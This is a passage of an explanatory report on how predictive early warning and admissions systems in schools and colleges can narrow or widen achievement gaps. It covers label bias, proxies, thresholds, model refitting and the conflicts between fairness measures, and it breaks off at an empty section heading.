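# Algorithmic decision systems in education and achievement gaps: evidence of harm and ways to limit it

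## What are these systems, and how could one widen an achievement gap?

Schools and universities use statistical predictions about individual students to decide who gets extra help, who gets a place or a scholarship, and which course a student enters. The most common tool is the early warning system, which uses records a school already keeps to estimate which students are likely to fail or drop out, so that staff can step in. Institutions often buy or build these systems to close achievement gaps, which are lasting differences between groups of students in results such as grades, test scores or graduation. Whether a tool's errors fall more heavily on some groups is a separate question from whether using it changes the gap, because a tool can narrow or widen a gap whether or not its errors are spread evenly.

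Nora is an imaginary ninth-grader at an American high school who has missed 12 percent of school days and failed algebra. The school's early warning system flags her as at risk, and her name goes onto a list that a counselor reads. What happens next varies by school. The U.S. Department of Education surveyed public high schools in 2014–15 and reported in a 2016 brief that, among schools with such a system, 85 percent responded to the data with a meeting of teachers and administrators, 83 percent with a meeting with parents, and 82 percent with a written plan for the student. Fewer required tutoring (61 percent) or assigned an adult mentor (37 percent).

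Ben has missed 4 percent of school days and passed all his courses, so the system doesn't flag him and nobody calls a meeting. But his family has lost its income, and he will leave school at seventeen to work. A teacher may notice, but nothing in his records would prompt anyone to check. If students like Ben come mostly from a group that already graduates less often, and students like Nora mostly from a group that does well, the extra help goes mostly to the group that already does better, and the gap can grow.

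### How a risk score is built

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a student is to have a particular bad outcome. Developers build the model from records of past students, whose outcomes are already known. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) followed the usual steps to build such a model from Virginia community college data.

They first had to pick a target outcome, the recorded result that a model learns to predict. They chose finishing a course with an A, B or C, so a D counted as failure, as did an F or a withdrawal. A D earns credit, but some Virginia programs don't count it toward their requirements, and other colleges typically won't accept it as transfer credit. Counting a D as a pass would also have been reasonable, and the model would then have flagged somewhat different students.

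Bird and colleagues then chose 287 predictors, including age, credits earned so far, grades in the course's prerequisites and the average grade other students had recently received in the course. Some colleges also use students' ID-card swipes and financial need, according to *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025). Bird and colleagues left race out of their basic models. Race, like sex and disability, is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that discrimination law covers. Leaving race out does not remove all information about it, because other variables can act as proxies. A postal code, for instance, carries information about race and income.

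Fitting the model means finding the weights on those predictors that best reproduce the known outcomes. Bird and colleagues fitted theirs on about 4.4 million records, each of one student in one course, from 2014 to 2018, then checked it on some 754,000 records from 2019. They used logistic regression, which adds up the weighted predictors into a total z and converts the total into a probability:

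p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that z = −3 + 0.1 × (percent of days missed) + 1 × (courses failed), using invented weights. Nora missed 12 percent of days and failed one course, so her z is −3 + 1.2 + 1 = −0.8, which gives a 31 percent chance of dropping out. Ben missed 4 percent and failed none, so his z is −3 + 0.4 = −2.6, which gives a 7 percent chance. More complex methods may improve accuracy only a little. When Bird and colleagues tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, their measure of accuracy rose by roughly 1 percent.

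Schools need a threshold to turn predicted probabilities into decisions, and the practical guide is how many students the staff can help. If counselors have time for 180 students, the school flags the 180 with the highest risk scores. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wisconsin's education department chose its threshold to balance the number of students in each risk category, and that it labels about 11 percent of students high-risk. So whether a student counts as "at risk" depends partly on staffing and administrative convenience.

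Many early warning systems use fixed rules rather than a fitted model, such as flagging any student who misses 10 percent of school days or fails a course.

### False alarms and misses

Every threshold produces two kinds of error. Here are invented counts for one group of 1,000 past students, in a school that flags 180 of them:

| | Did not graduate | Graduated | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
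| Flagged | 100 | 80 (false alarms) | 180 |
| Not flagged | 100 (misses) | 720 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the outcome is within the group, here 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. The false alarm rate is the share flagged among students who succeed, 80 of 800, or 10 percent. People often confuse it with the share of flagged students who succeed, which is 80 of 180, or 44 percent. The miss rate is the share not flagged among students who fail or leave, 100 of 200, or 50 percent. If the school loses a counselor and flags only the riskiest 90 students, the false alarm rate falls and the miss rate rises, even though the model hasn't changed.

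These counts are most reliable when they come from students who received no extra help as a result of their scores. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating prophecy", meaning that the school acts on it and the student graduates. In a table like the one above, that student would count as a false alarm, so a system that worked well would look inaccurate.

Published studies also differ on which forecast they call positive. Bird and colleagues treat predicted success as the positive result, so their "false positive" is what this report calls a miss. Auditors compare both error rates across groups. They also check calibration, which means that students with the same score have the same actual rate of the outcome, whatever their group. These checks can give conflicting results for the same model. A fairness correction is a change to the data, training or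 outputs that aims to reduce differences between groups.

### Supportive and selective use

The harm an error does to a student depends on how the prediction is used. In supportive use, a school uses it to decide who gets help, so a student the system misses can go without that help. In selective use, a school or college uses it to decide on a place, an award or a grade, so a student whose forecast is too low can be refused the place or award, or given a lower grade.

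If a model wrongly predicts that a capable student will fail, an advising office using the forecast will call her and perhaps offer a tutor she doesn't need, while an admissions office may reject her. Gándara and Anahideh trained models that wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white and Asian students. They point out that in admissions, such errors could shut out Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. In a support program, the same errors would send extra resources to Black and Hispanic students, some of whom would have managed without them, while white and Asian students at real risk went unnoticed.

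A claim that a model is biased against a group is incomplete unless it specifies what the predictions are used for. When predictions are used to offer support, the main concern is failing to flag students who need it, whereas when they are used to select students, it is rejecting those who would have succeeded. Selection also removes the chance that a prediction of failure will prompt help that prevents it. For example, a college that rejects an applicant because she probably won't graduate ensures that she won't graduate from that college.

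It isn't always clear whether a system helps or restricts a student. Even a supportive flag can take up a student's time. In the federal survey, for example, 62 percent of high schools with early warning systems assigned students to credit recovery courses. Course advice is harder to classify. An adviser who steers a student away from a demanding major because of a low forecast may mean to help, but the student still loses an opportunity, and Gándara and Anahideh warn that such recommendations could sort students into tracks by race.

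### From score to result

A prediction changes nobody's grades by itself. Between the score and the result stand a decision (does someone act on the flag?) and the help given (is it a form letter or a tutor three times a week?). In supportive use, the number of extra graduates a group gains is roughly this product:

students who would otherwise drop out × share of them flagged × share of those who get help × share of those for whom the help works

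The gap changes only if the whole chain adds more graduates per thousand students in one group than in the other. An unequal error rate is a difference in one link, and the other links can cancel it or make it worse.

Invented numbers make this concrete. Two groups have 1,000 students each. Without any system, 90 percent of the better-served group and 80 percent of the underserved group would graduate, a gap of 10 points. Now a school system introduces a tool that, in the better-served group, flags half of the would-be dropouts. Half of those get help, and the help works for one in five. That group gains 5 graduates and rises to 90.5 percent. For the underserved group, consider four cases:

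| What happens in the underserved group | Extra graduates | Graduation rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every link works equally well | 10 | 81.0% | 9.5 points |
| Miss rate of 60% instead of 50% | 8 | 80.8% | 9.7 points |
| Miss rate of 80% instead of 50% | 4 | 80.4% | 10.1 points |
| Same miss rate, but only one in five flagged students gets help | 4 | 80.4% | 10.1 points |

When the links are equal for both groups, the gap narrows a little, because the underserved group has more students who would graduate only with help. It still narrows if the model misses somewhat more of that group's at-risk students. It widens if the miss rate is high enough, and it widens by the same amount if the model's errors are equal but the underserved schools are short of tutors. An audit of the model alone would not detect that shortage. In every row, both groups do better than they would with no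 system, so a district could truthfully report that the tool raised graduation for both groups even as the gap grew.

(The arithmetic assumes that help does nothing for students who would have graduated anyway. False alarms still matter, since they use up staff time.)

Some evidence suggests that the later links vary between schools. In the federal survey, 51 percent of high schools with an early warning system said it was only sometimes or rarely coordinated with their other support strategies. Large schools were less likely than small ones to respond with a staff meeting (78 percent versus 88 percent) or to assign a case manager (21 percent versus 32 percent). High-poverty schools were more likely than low-poverty ones to assign adult mentors (42 percent versus 26 percent), so schools with poorer students don't always offer less help. However, the survey recorded only what kinds of help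 schools offered, not how much of it reached each student.

The American newspaper *Education Week* (2024) described a study by Yusuf Canbolat of one large urban district. The system there identified the students with severe attendance problems, but attendance improved for only some students. Pasco County, Florida, had a data dashboard and a system that sent alerts to teachers and social workers, yet about one in four of its students, and one in three of its low-income students, were chronically absent in 2022–23, according to the Strategic Data Project's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*. We can't tell from these figures what absence would have been without the alerts.

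### Where the systems came from and how widely schools use them

In the early 2000s, American politicians of both parties were alarmed at how many young people, especially poor ones, left high school without a diploma. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 pushed states to collect far more data on students, schools and districts. In 2007, two studies showed how such records could be used, one by Elaine Allensworth and John Easton in Chicago and the other by Robert Balfanz and colleagues in Philadelphia. Both used data from low-income, mostly Black and Hispanic public schools. Perdomo and colleagues date the boom in early warning systems to these studies.

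This work produced the "ABC" indicators: attendance, behavior and course performance. Education Week's *With So Many Kids Struggling in School* (2022) gives typical cut-offs, such as missing 10 percent or more of school days, or two or more detentions or suspensions. Chicago became a prominent example. The Data Quality Campaign (2024), which promotes the use of education data, credits the city's system with raising the share of high school students on track to graduate by nearly 30 percentage points in seven years. That is a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the indicators rather than from other changes Chicago made in those years.

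By 2014–15, 52 percent of American public high schools had an early warning system, according to a Department of Education survey. The latest national figure is from June 2025, when 62 percent of all public schools used a "universal screening tool" to identify at-risk students (Education Research Report, *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results*, 2025). The National Center for Education Statistics, which ran the 2025 survey, told schools in its questionnaire that early warning systems count as such tools (NCES, 2025). The two percentages don't make a trend, because the first covers only high schools. Both also count simple checklists along with fitted models, so they don't show how many schools use a model like the one Bird and colleagues built.

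Newer tools try to make predictions earlier. The Absence Forecast, from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, estimates a student's risk of chronic absence before the school year begins (Education Week, 2026).

*2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) has the most recent figures for colleges. In March and April 2026, 72 percent of the technology chiefs who answered said their institution used early alerts and student intervention systems, and 54 percent said it used predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early. For "financial aid optimization", which may well be selective use, 26 percent reported using predictions. Only 17 percent said they used no predictive analytics for student success. These figures are rough, because only 130 of the 2,379 people invited replied and the margin of error is 8 points. Bird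 and colleagues cite older estimates that nearly 40 percent of institutions used predictive analytics and over 80 percent of public colleges used early alerts.

Figures on the use of these systems are less complete outside the United States. In September 2026, Bayoumi (2026) reported in *«إنذار ذكي» لرصد تعثر الطلبة الأكاديمي في مدارس خاصة* that private schools in the United Arab Emirates had adopted "smart alert" programs that use AI to identify struggling students and plan help for them. Turkey's education ministry has started with a smaller, simpler system, which it prepared with the family ministry and UNICEF. The system tracks ninth-graders' absences in 75 schools in 15 provinces, according to Kalaycı (2026) in *MEB, Okul Terkini Önlemek İçin Erken Uyarı Sistemi Başlattı*, published on November 30, 2026.

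## How does a predictive model come to disadvantage underserved students?

When a system directs help to the wrong students, the cause is often a choice that seemed reasonable at the time. Some of these choices, such as which outcome to predict, come before anyone fits a model. Others come at the end, when a counselor reads the model's list of students and decides whom to call.

### Predicting dropout instead of need

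Schools want to know which students need help but rarely record this, so developers predict something schools do record, such as whether a student returned for a second year. They then treat a high risk of leaving as a sign of need. In *Fairness Theatre*, a study of a public college in Ontario, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) warn that the likelihood of dropping out does not reliably show who needs help.

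One reason is that "did not finish" lumps together students in very different situations. One student leaves because she works thirty hours a week, another leaves because he never learned enough algebra to pass calculus, and a third transfers to a university and may need no help. In a second model, built to predict degree completion, Bird and colleagues counted only a degree or certificate earned from a Virginia community college within six years. A student who transferred without one and later earned a bachelor's degree therefore counted as a non-completer.

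*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) shows with a simple model that lumping these students together matters even when the forecast is perfect. Suppose a student returns for a second year only if she has both enough time to study and the prerequisites for her courses. Of 1,000 students, 20 percent lack the time and, independently, 20 percent lack the prerequisites. Then 640 students return and 360 leave: 160 lack only time, 160 lack only the prerequisites, and 40 lack both. A perfect forecast identifies all 360 but not why they will leave. If the college tutors all of them, it keeps the 160 who lack only the prerequisites. A short calculus test would identify the 200 students without the prerequisites, and tutoring only them would keep the same 160. The test is a much worse forecast of who will leave, since it misses the 160 who lack only time, but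 it gets the same result with 160 fewer tutoring places.

A model that predicts which students will leave can widen an achievement gap when groups leave for different reasons and the college offers only one kind of help. If underserved students mostly leave for lack of money, and the college offers tutoring to every student the model flags, the tutoring will mostly benefit the other group, even if the model's error rates are the same for both.

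### Label bias

The outcome a model is trained to predict is sometimes recorded wrongly more often for one group of students than another, which statisticians call label bias. Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, give the example of a model that predicts school violence. If staff write up Black students for behavior they overlook in white students, the records will overstate violence among Black students, and a model trained on those records will too. Checking the model's predictions against the next year's records won't reveal the error, because the same staff write those too.

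Grades can have the same flaw. Rangel and Shi compared North Carolina teachers' assessments of fourth and fifth graders with blind evaluations. Teachers who had begun their careers in classrooms where white students arrived with much higher scores than Black students later judged Black students more negatively relative to their white classmates. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) lists several reasons that college grades can understate what disadvantaged students have achieved, including biased grading, poorer access to learning resources and stereotype threat, the pressure a student feels when a poor result might seem to confirm a stereotype about her group.

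Poor access to resources can reduce what students learn, while biased grading can give low grades to students who learned the material, making their records inaccurate. A support program should find a student who learned less because his school had no chemistry teacher.

Label bias can also hide students who need help. Suppose an underfunded school passes nearly everyone. Its records contain few failures, so its students get low risk scores. A district that allocates tutors by risk score will then send few tutors to that school.

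### Unequal information

A model can only tell students apart using what is on file, and schools have more on file about some students than others. Ben's records did not show that his family had lost its income. New students usually have the least on file. For first-term students, Bird and colleagues set every predictor based on college history to zero and added a marker for "first term". The marker shifts every new student's score by the same amount, so the model can separate new students only by details such as their age and the course they are taking.

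In a simplified example, a college has 400 new students and no data that distinguishes one from another. Of these students, 100 will fail, so the model gives all 400 a 25 percent risk. The 400 include 100 students from an underserved group, 40 of whom will fail. The college also has 100 returning students, 40 of whom will fail, but the model can use their past grades to give 50 of them a 70 percent risk and the other 50 a 10 percent risk. The college flags anyone above 30 percent.

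| | 100 new underserved students | 100 returning students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will fail | 40 | 40 |
| Risk scores | All at 25% | 50 at 70%, 50 at 10% |
| Flagged | 0 | 50 |
| Will fail and flagged | 0 | 35 |
| Miss rate | 100% | 12.5% |

Both groups fail at the same rate, but the system identifies 35 of the 40 returning students who will fail, while every new student who will fail goes without help. The 25 percent score is accurate for new students overall but too low for the underserved students among them. A group with a disproportionate share of new students will miss out on help more often. Black students in Virginia were in this position, and Bird and colleagues also found more bias among first-term students there.

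Colleges often know more about privileged applicants because they recognize their high schools and the people who write their letters (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020, *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*). A college with limited information about an applicant should estimate her ability as closer to the average. Suppose the average is 50 and two applicants both look like a 70. The college might estimate 66 for the one with a detailed, familiar file and 60 for the one with a thin file. If the cutoff is 65, only the first gets in, even if both really are a 70. Garg and colleagues show that a college can correct for letters or grades that are consistently too low for a whole group, but it generally can't correct for having noisier information about the group's members.

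Dropping a test requirement can make this worse, because the score may be the best evidence a college has about an applicant from an unfamiliar school. But requiring a test also keeps some students from applying. Garg and colleagues cite research finding that for every ten poor students who score college-ready on the SAT or ACT, another five would score that well but take neither exam. In their model, dropping the test can help or hurt, depending on how much the rest of the application reveals and how many people the requirement keeps from applying.

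### One model fitted mostly to the majority

The logistic regression described earlier gives each predictor the same weight for every group of students. If a predictor's relationship to the outcome differs between groups, the fitted weight mostly reflects the relationship in the largest group.

Suppose a college has 900 majority students and 100 minority students, and half of each group studies part-time. Among majority students, 40 percent of part-timers and 20 percent of full-timers fail. Among minority students the rates are reversed, perhaps because the part-timers are experienced workers taking one class at a time, while the full-timers also hold jobs. A model fitted to everyone gives part-timers a risk of 38 percent and full-timers 22 percent. If the college flags students with a risk above 30 percent, it flags all the part-timers and no full-timers. It misses 90 of the 270 majority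 students who will fail, or a third, and 20 of the 30 minority students, or two thirds.

In real data, differences between groups in what predicts outcomes are usually subtle. Bird and colleagues fitted separate models for Black and white students, and the two course models shared eight of their ten most important predictors. But age ranked second for white students and tenth for Black students, and the weight on college credits earned was more than twice as large for white students.

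A group may also be too small for a model to estimate anything about it reliably. Baker and Hawn describe a graduation model fitted at a university with a sample of more than 14,000 students, of whom 44 were indigenous. Its performance for those 44 was very unstable. Small school districts may have too few students overall, and according to *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) they may need to borrow records from other districts to fit a model at all. Those records may come from students whose lives are quite different. Combining populations can also make a model worse for every group, including the largest. Baker and Hawn report that software for detecting students' emotions worked worse for urban, rural and suburban students when trained on all three groups together than when trained on each separately.

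### Proxies

Proxies for race are hard to avoid. Nine of the ten most important predictors in the Virginia course model had different averages for Black and white students, even though the model didn't include postal code or family income. Such differences aren't harmful in themselves. Grades, for example, differ between groups but are direct evidence of how a student is doing.

Problems arise when a model predicts a student's results mainly from the groups she belongs to, because her score then reflects how other people in those groups did. McConvey and colleagues describe two fictional students based on patterns at the Ontario college. One is nineteen and the first in her family to go to college. She is managing well, but the model flags her, largely because of her postal code, funding source and parents' education. The other is an international student who is struggling with courses in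 his third language. The model scores him as likely to succeed because international students used to finish at high rates, so his adviser doesn't hear of him until he fails to register for the next term.

If a model's use of postal codes raises the risk scores of everyone in a poor neighborhood, students there may get more tutoring, but a scholarship committee using the same scores would turn down students because of where they live.

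### Thresholds set by staffing

Suppose two schools use the same accurate model, and each has one counselor with time for 50 students, so each flags the 50 with the highest predicted risk. At the better-off school, 50 students have a risk above 40 percent. At the poorer school, 150 do, and the 50 riskiest are all above 70 percent. A student with a 60 percent risk would get a call at the better-off school but not at the poorer one.

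The threshold also determines how much a model's other flaws matter and whom they hurt. In the example of the new and returning students, a threshold of 30 percent misses every new student who will fail. If the college hires more advisers and lowers the threshold to 20 percent, it flags all 100 of the new underserved students, including the 40 who will fail. Their miss rate goes from the highest to the lowest, but the college also flags 60 students who would have passed.

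### Past help in the training data

A predictive model can underestimate students' risk if it is trained on outcomes that successful help has already improved. Suppose that 100 ninth-graders have each failed three courses, and that 60 of them would drop out without help. The school flags all 100 and gives them mentors, and only 30 drop out. The district then refits its model on that year's records, and the new model gives students with three failed courses a 30 percent risk of dropping out. If the threshold for getting a mentor is 40 percent, next year's students with three failed courses get no mentors, and 60 percent of them drop out.

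A predictive model can disadvantage underserved students when it is refitted on outcomes that earlier help has already improved. If a mentoring program worked well for these students, they look safe in the data, and the school may take their mentors away because the next model rates them as low-risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this kind of refitting a "naive model replacement". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on forecasts that affect what they forecast, uses graduation predictions as an example and notes that the effect complicates both training and evaluating a model.

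Old data can also make students look riskier than they are. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses "zombie predictions", which overstate risk because the training data come from before a reform. The original examples come from American bail decisions, but a college could make the same mistake. If it stopped expelling students over small unpaid bills, a model trained on data from before the change would still give poor students high risk scores.

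### What staff do with a flag

Staff can also treat flagged students worse. In interviews for *Lost in Translation* (2022), five education experts raised concerns about risk scores. One said that many of these systems tend to stigmatize students. The interviews also covered how a label can discourage a student until the prediction comes true. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) adds that a risk label can reduce the support that faculty and advisers offer. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but general research on teachers' expectations makes them plausible. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* reports that white teachers expected far less of Black students than of similar white students, and that students whose teachers expected more of them finished college more often.

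Advisers may also steer flagged students toward easier courses. EAB's advising software, Navigate, had a feature called Major Explorer that showed advisers how a student's risk might fall if she switched to a "less risky" major. According to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), faculty and advisers at the universities it examined were rarely, if ever, told how the scores worked or trained to interpret them. Experts told The Markup that the feature would probably lead advisers to encourage Black students to leave science, math and engineering, but The Markup didn't measure how many students switched.

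Comparing a student's scores across majors can also mislead. If sociology students graduate more often than physics students, part of the reason may be who chooses sociology, so a student's lower score in physics doesn't show that she would do better by switching. Universities disagree about whether to use forecasts to suggest majors. Times Higher Education's *Minority students ‘may be penalised’ by learning analytics shift* reports that Georgia State University suggests new fields to some students and considers the objections overblown, since colleges have always talked to students about their majors. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County doesn't, because its associate provost thinks the tools still flag too many students who would have succeeded. It uses predictions only to find students at risk of failing a course and to support them in that course.

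Staff can also supply information that a model lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied five specially trained advisers at Georgia State who used an early warning system in a randomized trial. The advisers held 5,269 meetings and logged their actions in each from a list of 20, such as sending a student to career counseling. For five of those actions, the advisers' choices were related to students' later results in ways that the students' records couldn't explain. The researchers estimate that advisers plausibly used information from outside the records to target about two in three of their actions. The advisers' notes mention money trouble, personal circumstances and career plans. The statistical test can't prove that the advisers' judgment was good, but it suggests that conversations can reveal relevant information that a risk score leaves out.

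### What more data could fix

"More data" can mean records of more students or more information about each student, and the two help with different problems.

| Cause | Records of more students | More information about each student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome stands in badly for need | No help | Helps if it shows why a student is struggling |
| Label bias | No help | Can make things worse |
| Little on file about some students | Little help | Helps |
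| Model fitted mostly to the majority | Helps if the group is very small | Sometimes helps |
| Proxies | No help | Often helps |
| Threshold set by staffing | No help | Makes better use of the places, but adds none |
| Past help in the training data | No help | Helps if the school records who got help |
| Staff responses | No help | Little help |

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that adding a predictor can make a model worse when the recorded outcome is a biased measure of the true one (label bias). Developers usually assume that extra predictors can't hurt. The paper's main example is about arrests and policing, but it also applies to school discipline. If two students have two suspensions each, but one attends a school that suspends students for talking back and the other attends a school that rarely suspends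 anybody, the student at the strict school has probably behaved better. But she is also more likely to be suspended again, so adding the school to the model raises her risk score. The model then predicts suspensions better but behavior worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that, in general, developers should leave out a predictor if, among students whose records are otherwise alike, it is associated with a higher chance of the recorded outcome but a lower chance of the true one, or the reverse.

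Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on health care data, where a model predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical need. A model with 128 predictors, all about current health, found more high-need patients than one with 150 that added demographics and past spending. It also enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the program. To apply the rule, though, a developer needs some evidence about the true outcome, and the researchers suggest measuring it for at least a small sample. For a school, that could mean giving some students a blind-graded test.

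Adding more students to the training data does not always reduce a model's bias. To test whether a shortage of Black students in the data explained their models' bias, Bird and colleagues reduced the number of other students to match the number of Black students. They also tried giving Black students' records more weight. Neither step reduced the bias. But their course model alone had more than four million records, so these results are weak evidence about a group of 44. For groups that small, Baker and Hawn suggest pooling records from several universities. Bird and colleagues think new kinds of information would help their own models more, and name high school transcripts and surveys of incoming students as possible sources.

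A college that buys its model from a vendor usually can't change what the model predicts or which predictors it uses. Baker, Hawn and Lee, writing for the OECD, warn that some privacy rules would keep developers from collecting the data on race or disability they need to check whether a model works equally well for everyone. Baker and Hawn add that some schools can't afford good data systems, so a model is likely to have the least information about students at the poorest schools.

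## Why can the same model look biased in opposite directions?

An auditor who has data on race or disability must still decide what it means for a model to work equally well for two groups. There are several reasonable definitions, and a single model can violate one in a way that hurts the first group and violate another in a way that hurts the second.

### Five measures of fairness

Let Y be 1 if a student fails or leaves and 0 if she succeeds. Let F be 1 if the system flags her and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be her risk score. P_A and P_B are the shares of students within groups A and B, respectively.

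| Measure | Formal condition | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | P_A(F = 1) = P_B(F = 1) | The system flags the same share of each group |
| Equal opportunity | P_A(F = 0 given Y = 0) = P_B(F = 0 given Y = 0) | Students who would succeed have the same chance of avoiding a flag, so the false alarm rates are equal |
| Equalized odds | P_A(F = 1 given Y = y) = P_B(F = 1 given Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1 | The false alarm rates are equal, and so are the miss rates |
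| Calibration | P_A(Y = 1 given S = s) = P_B(Y = 1 given S = s), for every score s | Students with the same score fail at the same rate in both groups |
| Equal accuracy | AUC_A = AUC_B | The scores separate failing from succeeding students equally well in both groups |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen student who fails has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who succeeds, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks students perfectly has an AUC of 1.

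*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity. It defines equal opportunity in terms of an "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan: people who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan, whatever their group. Here the advantaged outcome is succeeding in college, so equal opportunity requires equal false alarm rates. Papers differ on which outcome they call positive, so *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, while *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on an open-source auditing toolkit, describes it as equal false negative rates. When a flag brings help, the matching condition is that students who would fail have the same chance of being flagged, whatever their group, which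 means equal miss rates.

### One model, two groups

Suppose a college scores 1,000 students in each of two groups on their risk of failing and flags everyone with a 50 percent risk. In group A, 900 students have a score of 10 percent and 100 have a score of 50 percent. In group B, 500 students have each score. The scores are exactly right, since in both groups a tenth of the students at 10 percent fail, and so do half of those at 50 percent.

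| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who fail | 140 (14%) | 300 (30%) |
| Flagged | 100 (10%) | 500 (50%) |
| False alarm rate | 50/860 (6%) | 250/700 (36%) |
| Miss rate | 90/140 (64%) | 50/300 (17%) |
| Failure rate among flagged students | 50% | 50% |
| Failure rate among unflagged students | 10% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.74 |

This model is perfectly calibrated but fails the other four tests. Among students who would succeed, it is six times as likely to flag those in group B as those in group A, which looks like bias against B. But it misses 64 percent of the students who will fail in group A and only 17 percent of those in group B, which looks like neglect of A. Correcting scores could not resolve this conflict, because every score is already right.

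Now suppose the scores are wrong for part of group B, perhaps because the college has less on file about those students. The students in B scored at a 10 percent risk of failing actually fail 20 percent of the time. B's false alarm rate is now 250/650, or 38 percent, still far above A's, and its miss rate is 100/350, or 29 percent, still less than half of A's. By these error rates, the college seems to flag group B too readily, but B's unflagged students are now twice as likely to fail as A's. If the college finds 140 more tutoring places and fills them at random from the students with 10 percent scores, about 90 go to group A and 50 to group B, and they reach about 19 students who would fail. Giving all 140 places to group B's students with 10 percent scores would reach 28.

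The system over-flags group B, since it flags more than a third of the group's successful students. It also under-serves group B, since the group's unflagged students are at greater risk than group A students with the same score. Bird and colleagues found this combination in Virginia, and audits of Wisconsin's system have also reached conflicting conclusions.

We can't tell from either description what happens to the achievement gap. Suppose that in the original example, where all the scores are right, every flagged student gets help, and the help works for one in five of those who would otherwise fail. Group A gains 10 successful students and its success rate rises from 86 to 87 percent, while group B gains 50 and its rate rises from 70 to 75 percent. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 12, even though group B's false alarm rate is six times group A's. If the college used the same flags to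 reject applicants, it would turn away 250 students from group B who would have succeeded, and 50 from group A.

### Why no score can pass every test

The conflict became widely known through criminal justice. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that defendants with a high-risk rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Two papers explained how both were right about the numbers.

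*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a model can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The first condition is calibration in a strict sense, so that in each group, for example, 30 percent of the students with a 30 percent score fail. The second is that students who fail have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that students who succeed do too. The last two conditions are equalized odds, adapted to scores instead of flags.

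The proof is short. In a group where a share p of students fail, let x be the average score of those who succeed and y the average score of those who fail. Calibration means that the group's average score equals its failure rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p

This rearranges to:

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is different, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, meaning every student who succeeds has a score of 0 percent and every student who fails has a score of 100 percent. In the example, x is 12 percent in group A and 24 percent in group B, and y is 24 percent in group A and 43 percent in group B. So students in group B who will succeed have, on average, the same risk score as students in group A who will fail.

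Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for flags. Let v be the share of flagged students who fail. When v is the same in both groups, a flag carries the same information about any student, a condition called predictive parity. In any group,

false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − miss rate)

In the example, v is 50 percent in both groups, so the middle term is 1. Group A's false alarm rate is 0.163 × 0.357, or 6 percent, and group B's is 0.429 × 0.833, or 36 percent. Even if the two miss rates were equal, B's false alarm rate would still be 2.6 times A's, because p / (1 − p) is 2.6 times as large in group B.

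The college can't equalize v and both error rates at once, so Chouldechova sets out three options. The college could keep v equal and also equalize the false alarm rates. It would then flag only about 80 of group B's 500 students with 50 percent scores and leave the other 420 without help, although their risk is the same. B's miss rate would rise from 17 to 87 percent. Or the college could keep v equal and equalize the miss rates, accepting more false alarms in group B. Or it could equalize both error rates and let a flag mean a higher risk in one group than in the other, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. Chouldechova thinks this last option may be best in at least some cases.

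There are few exceptions. A model can meet all the conditions when base rates are equal, though it won't do so automatically. The simplest way is to give every student the same score, which is useless for deciding whom to help. Chouldechova's formula also allows an exception when there are no false alarms, since v is then 1 and the middle term is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even nearly meeting all three of their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. These results hold for any method of scoring, so a panel of experienced counselors would face the same conflict.

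A gap in graduation rates between groups is a difference in base rates, so the conflict between fairness measures arises in the schools that buy these systems to close such a gap. It eases only as the gap closes.

A calibrated model can't satisfy statistical parity when groups have different base rates, because its scores average out to each group's base rate. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated model can still equalize one kind of error across groups, such as the miss rate, but that any method of doing this is no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. With such randomization, some students' scores would depend partly on chance.

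### Matching the measure to the use

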